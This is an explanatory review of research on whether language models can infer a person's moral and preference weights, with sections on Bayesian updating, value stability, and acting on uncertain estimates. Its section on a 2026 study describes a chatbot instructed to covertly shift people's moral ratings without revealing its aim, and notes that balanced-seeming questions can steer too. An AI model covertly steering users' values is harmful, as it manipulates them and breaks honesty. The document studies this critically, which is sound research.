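In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026), language models acted as flight-booking assistants. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights that differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A simulated user then revealed which flight they preferred. For each feature, the user had a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. The model had to infer these weights from the user's choices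 alone, as an assistant would infer how the receptionist weighs her friend against the rule.

After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights. They compared it with a "Bayesian Assistant", a program that starts by treating all 624 possible users as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule exactly after every choice. The table shows how often each assistant picked the user's preferred flight. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

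| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models learned little or nothing after the first round. Llama 3 70B learned the most, but after five rounds it was only as accurate as the exact calculation was after one. The models didn't improve meaningfully when they were asked to reason step by step, shown the flights in plain numbers, or given 30 rounds. These models are older and weaker than today's best, which may update better.

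### Training on educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on examples of the task. One version of each model learned from an assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted. Another learned from the Bayesian Assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The wrong guesses turned out to be better training material than the right answers. These are the final-round results for Gemma 2 9B, which trained only on flights:

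| Task | Untrained | Trained on true answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

A likely reason is that the true answer in an early round depends on preferences the user hasn't revealed yet, so the model can only partly predict it. The Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on evidence the model also has, which makes the rule behind it easier to learn.

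The shopping result matters most for the receptionist. The products came with written descriptions, and shoppers might want too many different things for the researchers to build an exact Bayesian program. Practice on flights still improved the model's shopping recommendations.

The researchers also tested the models on the choices of 500 real people. The untrained models predicted these choices well from the start but didn't improve over the rounds. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to people's predictable tastes, such as a preference for cheap flights. The models were in effect guessing what the average person would choose, which doesn't require knowing how an individual differs from the average. The trained models improved from round to round, but every system was less accurate than with simulated users because people's choices didn't always fit their stated preferences.

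With real people, the models trained on Bayesian guesses did better than the Bayesian Assistant. Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that language models cope better with inconsistent choices. However, the Bayesian Assistant gave every possible user the same prior probability, although most people like low prices. It was also built for users who always follow their weights. With a prior based on real travellers and a realistic noise parameter, it might have done as well as the trained models.

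### What the training changes inside a model

A model can give the right recommendation without keeping anything like a Bayesian estimate of the user. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, looked for such an estimate in the same trained models, mainly Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the exact calculation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true answers. Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version, as Bayes' rule requires.

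The researchers then used probes, simple statistical models that predict something from a language model's internal numbers. In the trained models' middle layers, probes could recover roughly what the exact calculation would give for the user's preferences. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match and an uninformed guess scores between 0.62 and 0.77, the best probes scored 0.25 for the model trained on Bayesian guesses and 0.40 for the one trained on true answers. Probes recovered almost nothing from the untrained model.

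Information can be present in a model without affecting what it recommends. To test for an effect, Tsvilodub and colleagues partly replaced a model's internal state with an average from conversations in which the evidence pointed to a strong like or dislike of one feature, such as long flights. If the model relies on its estimate of the user, its recommendation should change when the exact calculation's recommendation would change, and otherwise stay the same. The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 77% on this test, averaged over the two kinds of case. The model trained on true answers scored 52%, which the researchers describe as close to chance. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

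They also put the probes' estimates into the explicit formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the exact calculation only from 84% to 86% for the model trained on Bayesian guesses, but from 69% to 78% for the other model. The other model therefore held useful information about the user that its own recommendations didn't reflect.

The interventions don't show how a model combines new evidence with old, because they changed only the estimate held before the last round. They worked only when the researchers altered many layers and words at once. The researchers chose the layers and words that suited the model trained on Bayesian guesses, so the test may be unfair to the other model. How well a probe recovered the estimate in a given case was also not significantly related to how closely the model's choice followed the exact calculation. These results all come from one well-defined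 task with four features.

### Updates that shrink as the conversation grows

Five rounds are too few to show whether models keep updating correctly over time. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied longer interactions. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B played games against opponents with a hidden strategy, card or role. After each move, the researchers compared the change in a model's odds with the change that Bayes' rule required. They measured the model's internal estimates with probes and also asked the model directly for its estimates.

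In a simple repeated game, Llama's internal estimates changed by about the right amount at first, but too little later. The correlation between actual and correct updates fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of that game, and by turn 3 in poker and in a word game with a hidden impostor. In the early rounds, the estimates the models gave when asked followed Bayes' rule less closely than the internal ones, and they also got worse over time.

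This mistake could lead an assistant to misjudge the receptionist. Each time she chooses her friend in a balanced dilemma, the assistant should multiply the odds of "friend first" against "balanced" by 1.76. If the odds start at 1 to 2, two such answers should raise them to about 1.5 to 1, making "friend first" the more probable profile. An assistant that changed the log of the odds by only half the correct amount each time would reach just 0.9 to 1 and would still rate "balanced" as more probable.

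The models also had trouble identifying opponents whose behaviour depended on the circumstances. When two possible opponents differed only in how often they chose each action, the larger models' internal estimates identified the right one more than 75% of the time. When each opponent had one strategy for "blue" rounds and another for "red" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. Inferring a person's values presents a similar problem when, for example, they bend rules for a sick friend but not for a curious one.

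Language models can also lose track of answers they have already received. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, when playing 20 Questions, regularly suggested possibilities that earlier answers had ruled out. GPT-4o also became too confident too early, and both problems got worse as the game went on.

### Checking candidates and choosing questions

The simplest way to have a language model learn someone's preferences is to tell it to ask good questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, by Belinda Li and colleagues, is an early example of this approach, which Choudhury and colleagues use as their baseline. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, by Handa and colleagues (2024), instead adds an explicit Bayesian calculation outside the model.

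BED-LLM belongs to the second tradition. It leaves the language model unchanged and repeats the following steps in each turn:

1. The model proposes a varied list of candidates, such as people the player might be thinking of.
2. The model checks each candidate against every earlier answer. The program discards any candidate for whom one of those answers would have been too improbable, and gives the rest equal probability.
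3. The model suggests several multiple-choice questions and estimates how each remaining candidate would answer them.
4. The program calculates the expected information gain of each question and asks the best one.

In the researchers' illustration, asking "Is this person European?" provides 0.80 bits of information, because it splits the candidates and each has a clear answer. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal provides only 0.01 bits, because even knowing who the person was would hardly help predict the answer.

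Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on three subjects, and BED-LLM beat plain prompting in all 18 combinations. They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table shows how often GPT-4o had the right answer by the end of the game.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| BED-LLM without the check against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
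| BED-LLM, but GPT-4o judges which question is best | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Full BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Calculating information gain from candidates that contradict the evidence gave worse results than plain prompting for two of the three subjects. The calculation also mattered, since GPT-4o did much worse when it picked from the same kind of list by its own judgement.

BED-LLM helped less with film preferences. Language models simulated all 200 users in this test from written taste profiles, answering five questions as each user and then rating ten recommended films. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from plain prompting, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model.

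The check against earlier answers suits facts better than values, because a person's answers don't follow their values perfectly. Suppose the candidates are always the three profiles from the friend-or-rule example, and the program discards any profile that gives one of the receptionist's answers a probability below 20%. After two "friend" answers, the program has discarded "rule first" and gives the other two profiles 50% each, while Bayes' rule gives "friend first" 60%. If her next answer favours the rule, the program also discards "friend first" and gives "balanced" a probability of 100%. Bayes' rule would leave a 26% chance that she puts her friend first.

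Lowering the threshold to 10% would be no better, because the program would then never discard any of the three profiles and would learn nothing. Choudhury and colleagues use this shortcut because a full Bayesian update takes too much computing when the candidates could be anything a language model can name. For a short list of value weights, the full update takes very little computing, so an assistant doesn't need the shortcut.

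### Teaching a model to ask

Running such a procedure at every turn also takes a lot of computation. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian questioner, so that the model could later work without it. In one task, the questioner had to recommend a film to a simulated user who had hidden weights on eight attributes. It could ask the user for ten comparisons between pairs of films, and then had to pick one of 40 other films.

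The untrained 8B model produced no valid film questions because it didn't follow the required format. A fairer test used the larger Llama 3.1 70B and restricted it to valid questions. The 70B model chose the most informative of the 190 possible pairs 0.2% of the time, compared with about 0.5% expected from random choice. In a second task, working out hidden electronic circuits, it chose a best question 30% of the time, compared with 28% for a program that asked at random.

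The 70B model's film questions fell short of the best available by an average of 0.39 bits, a large loss when a yes-or-no answer can provide at most 1 bit. The trained 8B model still found the best pair only 6.6% of the time, but its choices were closer to the best, with an average loss of 0.23 bits.

Training improved the recommendations far more than these figures show. The film the 8B model recommended ranked about 20th of 40 for the user before training and about fifth afterwards. The model picked the user's favourite 34.5% of the time after training, up from 3.2%, while the Bayesian questioner it imitated did so 41% of the time.

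This worked only when the model also learned to write down its current estimate of the user's weights before each question, and a score for every film before its recommendation. A version that learned only which questions to ask and which film to recommend found the favourite 8.5% of the time. An ideal calculation using the same answers found it 30.5% of the time, so the model had asked fairly useful questions but couldn't work out what the answers implied.

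The skill didn't carry over to new kinds of task. Li and colleagues trained models on two of their three tasks and tested them on the third. A model trained on guessing words and decoding circuits found the favourite film 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the untrained model. One trained on words and films asked worse questions about circuits than the untrained model did. The models that transferred from flights to shopping never had to decide what to ask, and flights, hotels and shopping all involve inferring preferences from choices. Guessing a word and decoding a circuit have less in common with choosing a film. A model trained to ask about films may therefore be no better at asking about friends and rules.

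### Who should hold the weights?

A developer could have the language model question the receptionist, interpret her replies, estimate her value weights and give the advice. Alternatively, the developer could use the language model only to interpret her replies, and have a separate statistical model hold the probabilities of her possible value profiles and update them by Bayes' rule.

Suppose she says, "I'd probably just look, if she was that worried." The language model classes this as choosing the friend, and tests on other people's remarks show that such labels are right 90% of the time. The chance of a "friend" label is then:

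0.9 × *p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the chance that someone with a given profile would choose the friend. Starting from the original prior, the statistical model raises the probability of "friend first" from 0.25 to 0.40, instead of the 0.44 it would reach if the label were certain. It stores that figure, so the estimate can't drift or contradict earlier answers as the conversation gets longer. A developer can also inspect it, or replace the prior with one from a survey.

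Several results favour splitting the work, although most of them don't test the split in which a statistical model uses a language model's readings of what people say. Qiu and colleagues asked their models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, then used an explicit formula to turn the ratings into recommendations. This was generally more accurate than asking the models for a recommendation. In the repeated game that Sobotka and colleagues studied, playing the best response to a model's own internal estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. These results show that models often fail to act on what they have inferred. In both cases the language model still formed the estimate, and the formula was only used to choose a recommendation or move, so the results don't show how well a statistical model would do at the estimation itself.

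BED-LLM comes closer to what the theory requires, because the program keeps the list of candidates and the language model estimates how each one would answer. The Bayesian Assistant's 81% shows how well an explicit update can work when there is nothing to interpret. In a real conversation, the update would also be subject to the errors models make when they infer values from what people say.

The split design also depends on the developer's list of values. If the list leaves out security, the design cannot account for the receptionist's fear of losing her job. A language model working alone could respond to her fear without anyone having planned for it, and the shopping results suggest that this flexibility is useful.

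For the receptionist, the split design looks better because only a few values are in conflict, survey data can supply the prior, and the arithmetic is easy. The language model could also report any consideration missing from the list, so that the assistant asks about it before updating. For open-ended requests with no agreed list, training a language model on Bayesian examples may be the only practical option.

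### How far flights and films resemble values

The flight task has the same mathematical form as the receptionist's dilemma: hidden weights, a weighted sum and a choice. But every flight has an exact price and duration, whereas people can disagree about how much opening the record would serve loyalty.

The receptionist would also be giving a different kind of evidence, because she would be describing what she might do and may care what the assistant thinks of her. The simulated travellers always chose the flight that best fitted their weights, and the film users never tried to impress anyone. Real people choosing flights had little reason to flatter themselves, but they still departed from their stated preferences often enough to lower every system's accuracy.

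The failures are probably better evidence than the successes of how models would handle moral values. Moral values are harder to infer than flight preferences because the features are vague and the answers are less reliable, so a model that can't keep track of someone's preferences over four printed features is unlikely to manage it with values, and one that can may still fail. Models might have an advantage with values because they were trained on a great deal of writing about moral conflicts, which may give them good guesses about most people. Those guesses would help with the average person, as they did with travellers who like cheap flights, but they wouldn't help the assistant notice how the receptionist differs from the average.

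Developers could make the test more relevant by simulating people from survey respondents' value profiles and having them answer dilemmas with realistic noise. They could train a model on a Bayesian program's guesses about the simulated people, then test it on real people's answers to dilemmas the model hadn't seen. Since Li and colleagues found no transfer between dissimilar tasks, the training would probably have to include conflicts between values, not just more flight tasks.

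## Are there stable weights to find, and does asking change them?

Even an assistant that updates perfectly needs something fairly steady to estimate. If the receptionist's weights shift from day to day, what she says on Monday is little help in estimating her weights on Friday. And if the assistant's questions shift her weights, its estimate will partly reflect the questions.

### Stability over years

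The most direct test of stability is to repeat a questionnaire years later. Random error lowers the correlation between the two sets of scores, so it understates how stable the values are:

retest correlation = reliability × correlation between the real values at the two times

The formula assumes that the questionnaire is equally reliable both times and that its errors on the two occasions are unrelated. Suppose the PVQ-RR, with its average reliability of .72 for the nineteen values, gave a retest correlation of .60 after several years. The real values would then correlate at about .83, so most people would have kept roughly their place relative to others. A retest correlation doesn't show changes that everyone shares, such as a whole population coming to care more about security.

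Behaviour provides indirect evidence of stable weights. In the Australian samples that Lake and colleagues followed, people's most important values were still related to what they did two years later. That would be surprising if people had made up their ratings on the day, although steady circumstances, such as belonging to a church, could keep both their values and their behaviour from changing.

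An assistant needs more than this, because a person can keep the same general priorities for years and still decide the same dilemma differently from one day to the next.

### The same choice on ten days

The figure of 10–18% changed answers that helped to set the noise parameter comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another which of two patients should get a kidney. Each person took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks and judged 60 pairs of patients in each.

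Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and in the second study they appeared twice per session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features so that people would be less likely to recognise a pair. People disagreed about three of the six pairs. The other three were easy, such as a choice between a patient who would gain 20 years of life and one who would gain five and had waited less time.

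In the second study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86–88% of the time on the divisive pairs. Misclicks probably don't explain the difference, because people were asked to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time.

Those percentages make people look steadier than they are, because even someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would match their own more common answer about 59% of the time. An assistant that asks a question once also needs to know how often the person would answer differently if asked again. Based on the averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report, that would happen about one time in five for the divisive pairs.

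They also cite research on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8–20% of participants changed their answer.

Unfortunately, the questions that distinguish people are also the ones on which a person is most likely to waver.

### Noise or a change of mind

Steady weights could produce this pattern. In the additive model with a random term, a person's answers vary most when the two totals are close. As the model predicts, Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers more on pairs they considered difficult and took longer over.

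They also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The models from different sessions made significantly different predictions, which is harder to reconcile with steady weights.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) treat unstable answers as a problem for aligning AI with human feedback. An assistant should average over noise, but if the person has really changed their mind, it should give their old answers less weight.

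The order of the answers can help tell the two apart. Suppose the receptionist answers one balanced dilemma on each of six days, choosing the friend three times and then the rule three times. If she is balanced throughout, this sequence, like any other, has a probability of 1.6%. If she switched from "friend first" to "rule first" at some unknown point in the six days, it has a probability of about 12%, nearly eight times as high.

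If she had given the same six answers in the order friend, rule, friend, rule, rule, friend, a single switch would explain them about four times worse than balance would. An assistant that only counted her answers would treat both orders the same.

The assistant also has to consider how common such switches are. If only 5% of people change their minds that completely within a week, the tidy sequence raises the probability of a switch to 29%. Her answers to related dilemmas would help distinguish a real change from a slip, because only a real change should affect those answers too.

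The time between answers can help show why they differ. If the only cause is noise, two answers from the same hour should differ as often as two answers given two weeks apart. Gradual change would make the answers given two weeks apart differ more often, while a daily mood would make answers match within a session but not between sessions.

Asking her why she changed her answer may be quicker. She may have changed a belief, such as one about the access logs, rather than a weight.

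### Preferences built on the spot

Calling errors in a measured weight "noise" assumes that the person has a true weight. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no ready-made preference to report and build one when asked.

The best-known evidence that answers depend on how the question is asked is preference reversal. Many people choose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, yet many of the same people put a higher price on the second bet. Asking for a price seems to draw attention to the size of the prize. If people were reporting a stored preference, both questions should give the same ranking.

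The receptionist might do something similar. "Would you open the record?" may make her think about the hospital, and "How would your friend feel if you refused?" about her friend. An assistant would infer different weights from the two answers, and neither set would be her real weights.

The usual reply is that people build their preferences from lasting concerns. Each person's repeated answers to the divisive kidney pairs agreed much more often than coin tosses would, which we wouldn't expect if people started from nothing each time. On this view, the receptionist has long-standing concerns for both her friend and the rule, and the wording affects how much attention she gives each in the moment.

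Some of the instability in the kidney study may have come from this kind of construction, since the features appeared in a different order each time. The two views lead to much the same practice for an assistant. It should vary the wording and which details come first, and trust a weight more if it stays about the same when they change. If her answers change with the wording, a wide range describes her better than any single number.

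### What one choice at a time leaves out

Some standards, even stable ones, can't show up in choices between two options, because what they recommend in one case depends on what happens in the others. Flanigan and Si call this dependence inseparability.

The proof uses two people and two goods. In a hospital version, the receptionist has two spare appointments and two patients, one of whom is her cousin. She mostly wants each patient to get one appointment, and she slightly favours her cousin. Suppose the system asks only who should get the morning appointment. Fairness can't settle that, because the fair answer depends on who gets the afternoon one. So she goes by her slight favouritism and names her cousin. For the same reason, she names her cousin again when the system asks about the afternoon.

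A system that learned from these answers would give her cousin both appointments. If she gives fairness a weight of 0.95 and family 0.05, that plan is worth 0.05 to her, while one appointment each is worth 0.975. Flanigan and Si prove that such answers can't reveal the weight on fairness at all, so more questions of the same kind wouldn't help.

Other standards leave evidence that a system can misread. In one example, the system can't distinguish someone who wants one person to get slightly more than half of the benefit from someone who wants that person to get everything.

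The proof assumes that people treat every way of settling the other cases as equally relevant. In practice, the receptionist would often know who had the afternoon appointment and answer accordingly. She would then give different answers to what looks like the same question, and a system without information about the afternoon appointment would treat the differences as noise, even though they came from her trying to be fair.

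These results are about rules that apply to many cases, so they matter less for a single decision about tonight's test result. They matter more if the assistant handles requests for her every week, because it is then following a rule, even if it is unwritten.

Adding everything up also hides the difference between being torn and not caring. Suppose the reasons for opening the record score 0.45 and those against score 0.40, while in a trivial case the scores are 0.06 and 0.01. The difference is 0.05 both times, so an additive model predicts the same behaviour. Flanigan and Si keep the two scores separate, so their model can represent her as torn in the serious case and indifferent in the trivial one. One person in the kidney interviews they analysed said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

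They propose asking people to describe their standards in words first, then using those descriptions to interpret their choices. They haven't tested this on people, and they acknowledge that much could go wrong in turning a phrase like "be fair" into a formula. For a standard like the receptionist's fairness, the system would also have to ask her to compare whole plans, such as one appointment each against two for her cousin.

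### Values that rule options out

Some people hold values they refuse to trade against anything else, especially money. Psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called these "protected values" in a 1997 paper. For example, the receptionist might refuse to ever open a record without the patient's consent, whatever the reason.

An additive model can reproduce this only by giving privacy a very large weight. It would then predict that she would give up almost anything to prevent a trivial breach, such as a visitor reading a name off the appointment list, and she probably wouldn't. A more accurate model first removes the options she has ruled out and then adds up the weights for the rest.

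To find out whether she has such a limit, the assistant can raise the stakes. Suppose 20% of people have an absolute limit here, and the others would refuse 80%, 60% and 40% of the time as the friend's need grows. If she refuses all three times, the probability that she has a limit rises from 20% to only about 57%, because some people without a limit would also refuse each time. Her own "never" is evidence too, but she may not have thought about an extreme case when she said it.

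### Weights that depend on the setting

A person may also have one set of weights at work and another at home. Suppose 60% of the variation in how much people value rules comes from differences between people, and the other 40% from differences between the settings each person moves in. Someone's weight at work would then correlate at .60 with their weight at home. Even knowing the receptionist's weight on rules at the hospital exactly would reduce the typical error in guessing her weight at home by only 20%.

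A developer could treat settings like groups in a hierarchical model, with a general weight for each person and an adjustment for each setting. But a few answers can hardly determine the general weight, let alone several adjustments.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, drop numerical weights and ask what a person pays attention to in a particular situation. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely instrumental. If you're choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, wanting a place that allows an intimate conversation is one of your values, but needing it to be open is merely instrumental.

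In their method, GPT-4 first interviews the person. If someone answers with a slogan, the model asks what good thing the slogan protects, when the person has lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so. It then writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person attends to. A word like "honesty" can lead to several cards, such as one about admitting the limits of your evidence and another about speaking from the heart when it feels risky.

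Participants compare the cards to build a "moral graph." GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another in a given context, and participants say whether each person became wiser. The graph links the two values if most participants say yes. Klingefjord and colleagues consider a new value wiser if it clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else. A change of mind can therefore be progress, and an assistant that averaged the person's old and new values would lose what the person had learned.

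Five hundred Americans tried this, each choosing one of three topics: advice for a Christian girl considering an abortion, a son who won't do his homework, or the weapons that rioters used on January 6. The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 links. Nearly everyone (97%) ended up with a card, and 89% felt well represented.

The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants could edit their card until they were satisfied with it. Nobody checked whether the cards predicted what participants did. The graph's links record which value most people consider wiser, so they can't show how one person ranks two values. Klingefjord and colleagues designed the graph to guide an AI system that serves a whole population.

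The interview could still help the receptionist's assistant. The assistant might learn that by "loyalty" she means making sure her friend isn't alone with bad news, which she can do without opening the record. If loyalty to her friend still conflicts with the rule, the assistant needs to know which matters more to her, and a card doesn't contain that.

Participants also said the process gave them a clearer idea of what was important to them. They may have discovered values they already held or formed new ones with GPT-4's help. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people, and say the size of the effect needs more study.

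### A chatbot that tried to change people's minds

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot influences people on purpose (*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*). They recruited 53 people (average age 23) through the University of Hong Kong. Each person read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral each was on a scale from 1 to 9.

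After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scene again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. Its instructions were to persuade through questions and comparisons and never to reveal its aim. In the other four rounds, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 people rated the scenes again.

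| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encouraged a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Encouraged a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations straight after the conversation and 1.04 to more than 2 at the follow-up two weeks later. They say the effect grew stronger, but the ratings at those two times weren't significantly different.

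The design makes it hard to tell how much of the change persuasion caused. The chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way on their own because some of them were extreme by chance. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at neutral-chat scenes that people had first rated above or below 5. Those ratings didn't change significantly straight after the chat, while the steered ones did, so the immediate effect looks real.

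The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, while the steered ones stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion persisted, but it also means that the neutral ratings were moving toward the steered ones. For these matched scenes, they tested the change during the session and the change afterwards, but not the total change from the first rating to the last.

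It is also doubtful that the conversations changed anyone's values. The chatbot argued for leniency by pointing to things like the wrongdoer's motives and the pressure they were under, which affect how a participant understands the scene. A participant could decide that the manager was desperate and still care just as much about fairness. Ratings of deserved punishment changed less consistently, and the study didn't measure value priorities.

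Participants rated the steering chatbot and the neutral one as about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues concluded from this that participants hadn't noticed the influence. But the researchers didn't ask them whether they had noticed, and someone can realise that a chatbot is arguing for one side and still like it.

### Questions that aren't meant to persuade

An assistant used only to learn the receptionist's values has no target rating to push her towards. Teng and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the assistant's questions would still change her mind, because the neutral chats weren't about morality. Five minutes of open-minded moral discussion might also have moved people towards the middle by making them consider the other side.

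In the neutral condition, rating a scene twice in quick succession hardly changed the average rating. That is mildly reassuring about repeated questions, though some people's ratings may have risen while others' fell. Feedback seems riskier, since Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier kidney study in which people's answers varied with the kind of feedback they received and its source. Gemini's explanations also led some VAPT participants to doubt their own answers.

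Asking is hard to separate from steering in practice, since the persuasive chatbot worked largely by asking questions. "Could anyone be harmed if you looked?" and "How long has your friend been waiting?" are both reasonable questions to ask the receptionist. An assistant that asked only the question about harm would be doing much the same as a chatbot instructed to make her stricter, even if nobody intended it.

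Developers could measure this effect by randomly assigning people to four groups. Three groups would discuss a dilemma with an assistant that asks either balanced questions, questions only about the rule, or questions only about the friend, while a control group would write about the dilemma on their own. Everyone would complete a values questionnaire a week before and a week after. If the balanced group changed no more than the control group, developers would have good reason to think that balanced questions leave people's values roughly unchanged.

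## What should a system do with an uncertain estimate?

Suppose the assistant has asked the receptionist two balanced questions and she has chosen her friend both times. It now estimates a 60% chance that she puts her friend first, a 39% chance that she is balanced, and a 1% chance that she puts the rule first. She still wants to know what to do tonight.

### Acting on the estimate or asking again

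The simplest policy is to advise her as if the most probable profile were hers. The assistant could instead average the profiles, weighted by probability, or give advice only when every plausible profile supports it. It could also ask another question, or show her the estimate and invite her to correct it.

Suppose the hospital dismisses staff who open records without a work reason. We can score mistakes in points by the receptionist's own values. If she puts her friend first, advising her to refuse is a 4-point mistake, because her friend spends the night worrying. Advising her to open the record is an 8-point mistake if she is balanced and a 20-point mistake if she puts the rule first.

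The assistant could also ask whether she would still look if she might lose the job by doing so. Suppose her answer points to the right advice 90% of the time, whatever her profile, and the time and patience the question takes from her count as a loss of half a point.

| What the assistant does | Loss if rule first (1%) | Loss if balanced (39%) | Loss if friend first (60%) | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
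| Advises opening the record | 20 | 8 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Advises refusing | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Asks, then advises | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Opening the record suits the most probable profile but has the highest expected loss. The assistant should advise opening it straight away only if the probability of "friend first" is above about 89%, or above about two thirds if it couldn't ask a question first. (Both figures assume the other two profiles stay in the same proportion to each other.) Asking is the best choice here, and would remain so until the loss from asking reached about 1.8 points. These points are invented, and real ones would be rough guesses, but knowing which mistake is worse is often helpful enough.

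Refusing scores higher under the average profile, so it is the better option if the assistant can't ask. When an option's worth is a weighted sum, the average weights give its expected worth, even if nobody has the average profile. This stops working if the receptionist may have an absolute limit, because a weighted sum may not describe her values. The average also leaves out how uncertain the assistant is, so it can't show whether a question is worth asking.

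Requiring all plausible profiles to agree would also lead the assistant to ask. With more values and wider ranges, though, some profile will nearly always disagree, and giving no advice also leaves the friend waiting. The policy is more useful for finding other options. If a nurse could phone the friend with the result, and this lowered the score by no more than a point under any profile, the assistant could suggest it without asking anything.

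Showing the person the estimate makes the most sense when similar decisions will come up again, because one correction can improve many later answers. It is a weaker check on the immediate advice, because some VAPT participants began to doubt their own answers after reading Gemini's explanations.

Even if the estimate were certain, it wouldn't settle what the assistant should do. Privacy rules protect patients, so the assistant might decline to help her open a record no matter how she ranks friends and rules.

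### Values and factual beliefs

The assistant can respect the receptionist's weights without accepting everything she believes. She supplies the weights in the weighted sum, but how well each option serves a value depends partly on facts.

In the first version of her dilemma, opening the record was worth 6*b* − 4*r* more than refusing, where *b* is her weight on helping friends and *r* her weight on rules. With both weights at 1, opening comes out ahead by 2 points. But refusing scored only 3 out of 10 for helping the friend, on the assumption that the friend would have to wait. If the friend can read the result online tonight, refusing might score 8. The difference would then be *b* − 4*r*, and refusing would come out ahead by 3 points with no change in her values.

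If an assistant kept quiet about the online result because she seemed determined to look, it would be helping her act on a mistake. The assistant should also correct her if she wrongly believes that the hospital doesn't log access to records, even if she would rather not hear it.

Some of the scores aren't purely factual. She can judge better than the assistant whether refusing would be disloyal. The assistant also can't check many religious beliefs, but it can help someone work out what follows from a belief without claiming to share it.

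### Mirroring a person's values or offering opposing reasons

Once the facts are right, the assistant still has to choose which reasons to give her. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) note in *Model vs. User* that a model may mirror a user's values to fit their circumstances or voice contrasting ones. They cite research in which exposure to opposing reasons made people view ideological opponents less negatively, and other work suggesting that perspectives from language models can enrich deliberation.

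The case for mirroring is that the job and the friendship are hers. An assistant with millions of users could also push them all in the same direction if it always raised the same objection. Giving opposing reasons could do harm too, since a chatbot has shifted people's moral judgements in five minutes, at least temporarily.

One reason for challenge is that the estimate may be wrong. In the example, there is a 40% chance that she doesn't put her friend first. If the assistant gives her only reasons about friendship, she may repeat them, and the assistant may then count her words as new evidence for its first guess. Another reason is that she may want help to change, for example if she keeps taking Friday shifts and regretting it.

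The dispute is easier to settle if the opposing reasons come from values she already holds. The assistant could remind her that she said patients trust her, then leave the decision to her. That seems worth doing when a mistake would be serious, but tiresome when she only wants a message drafted. The research that Liscio and colleagues cite concerns political opponents and policy discussions, so it gives limited support for challenging people about private decisions.

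### Whether models keep to a value over ten turns

Either approach requires a model to keep expressing its intended values. Liscio and colleagues tested whether models do this by staging conversations between two language models. Gemma 4 31B played the user, and Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.1 70B played the assistant. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, and five set universalism against power.

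Each conversation lasted ten turns. The researchers could instruct the simulated user to press for either value and steer the assistant towards the same value or the opposite one. They ran 570 combinations of model, scenario and steering five times each, for a total of 2,850 conversations.

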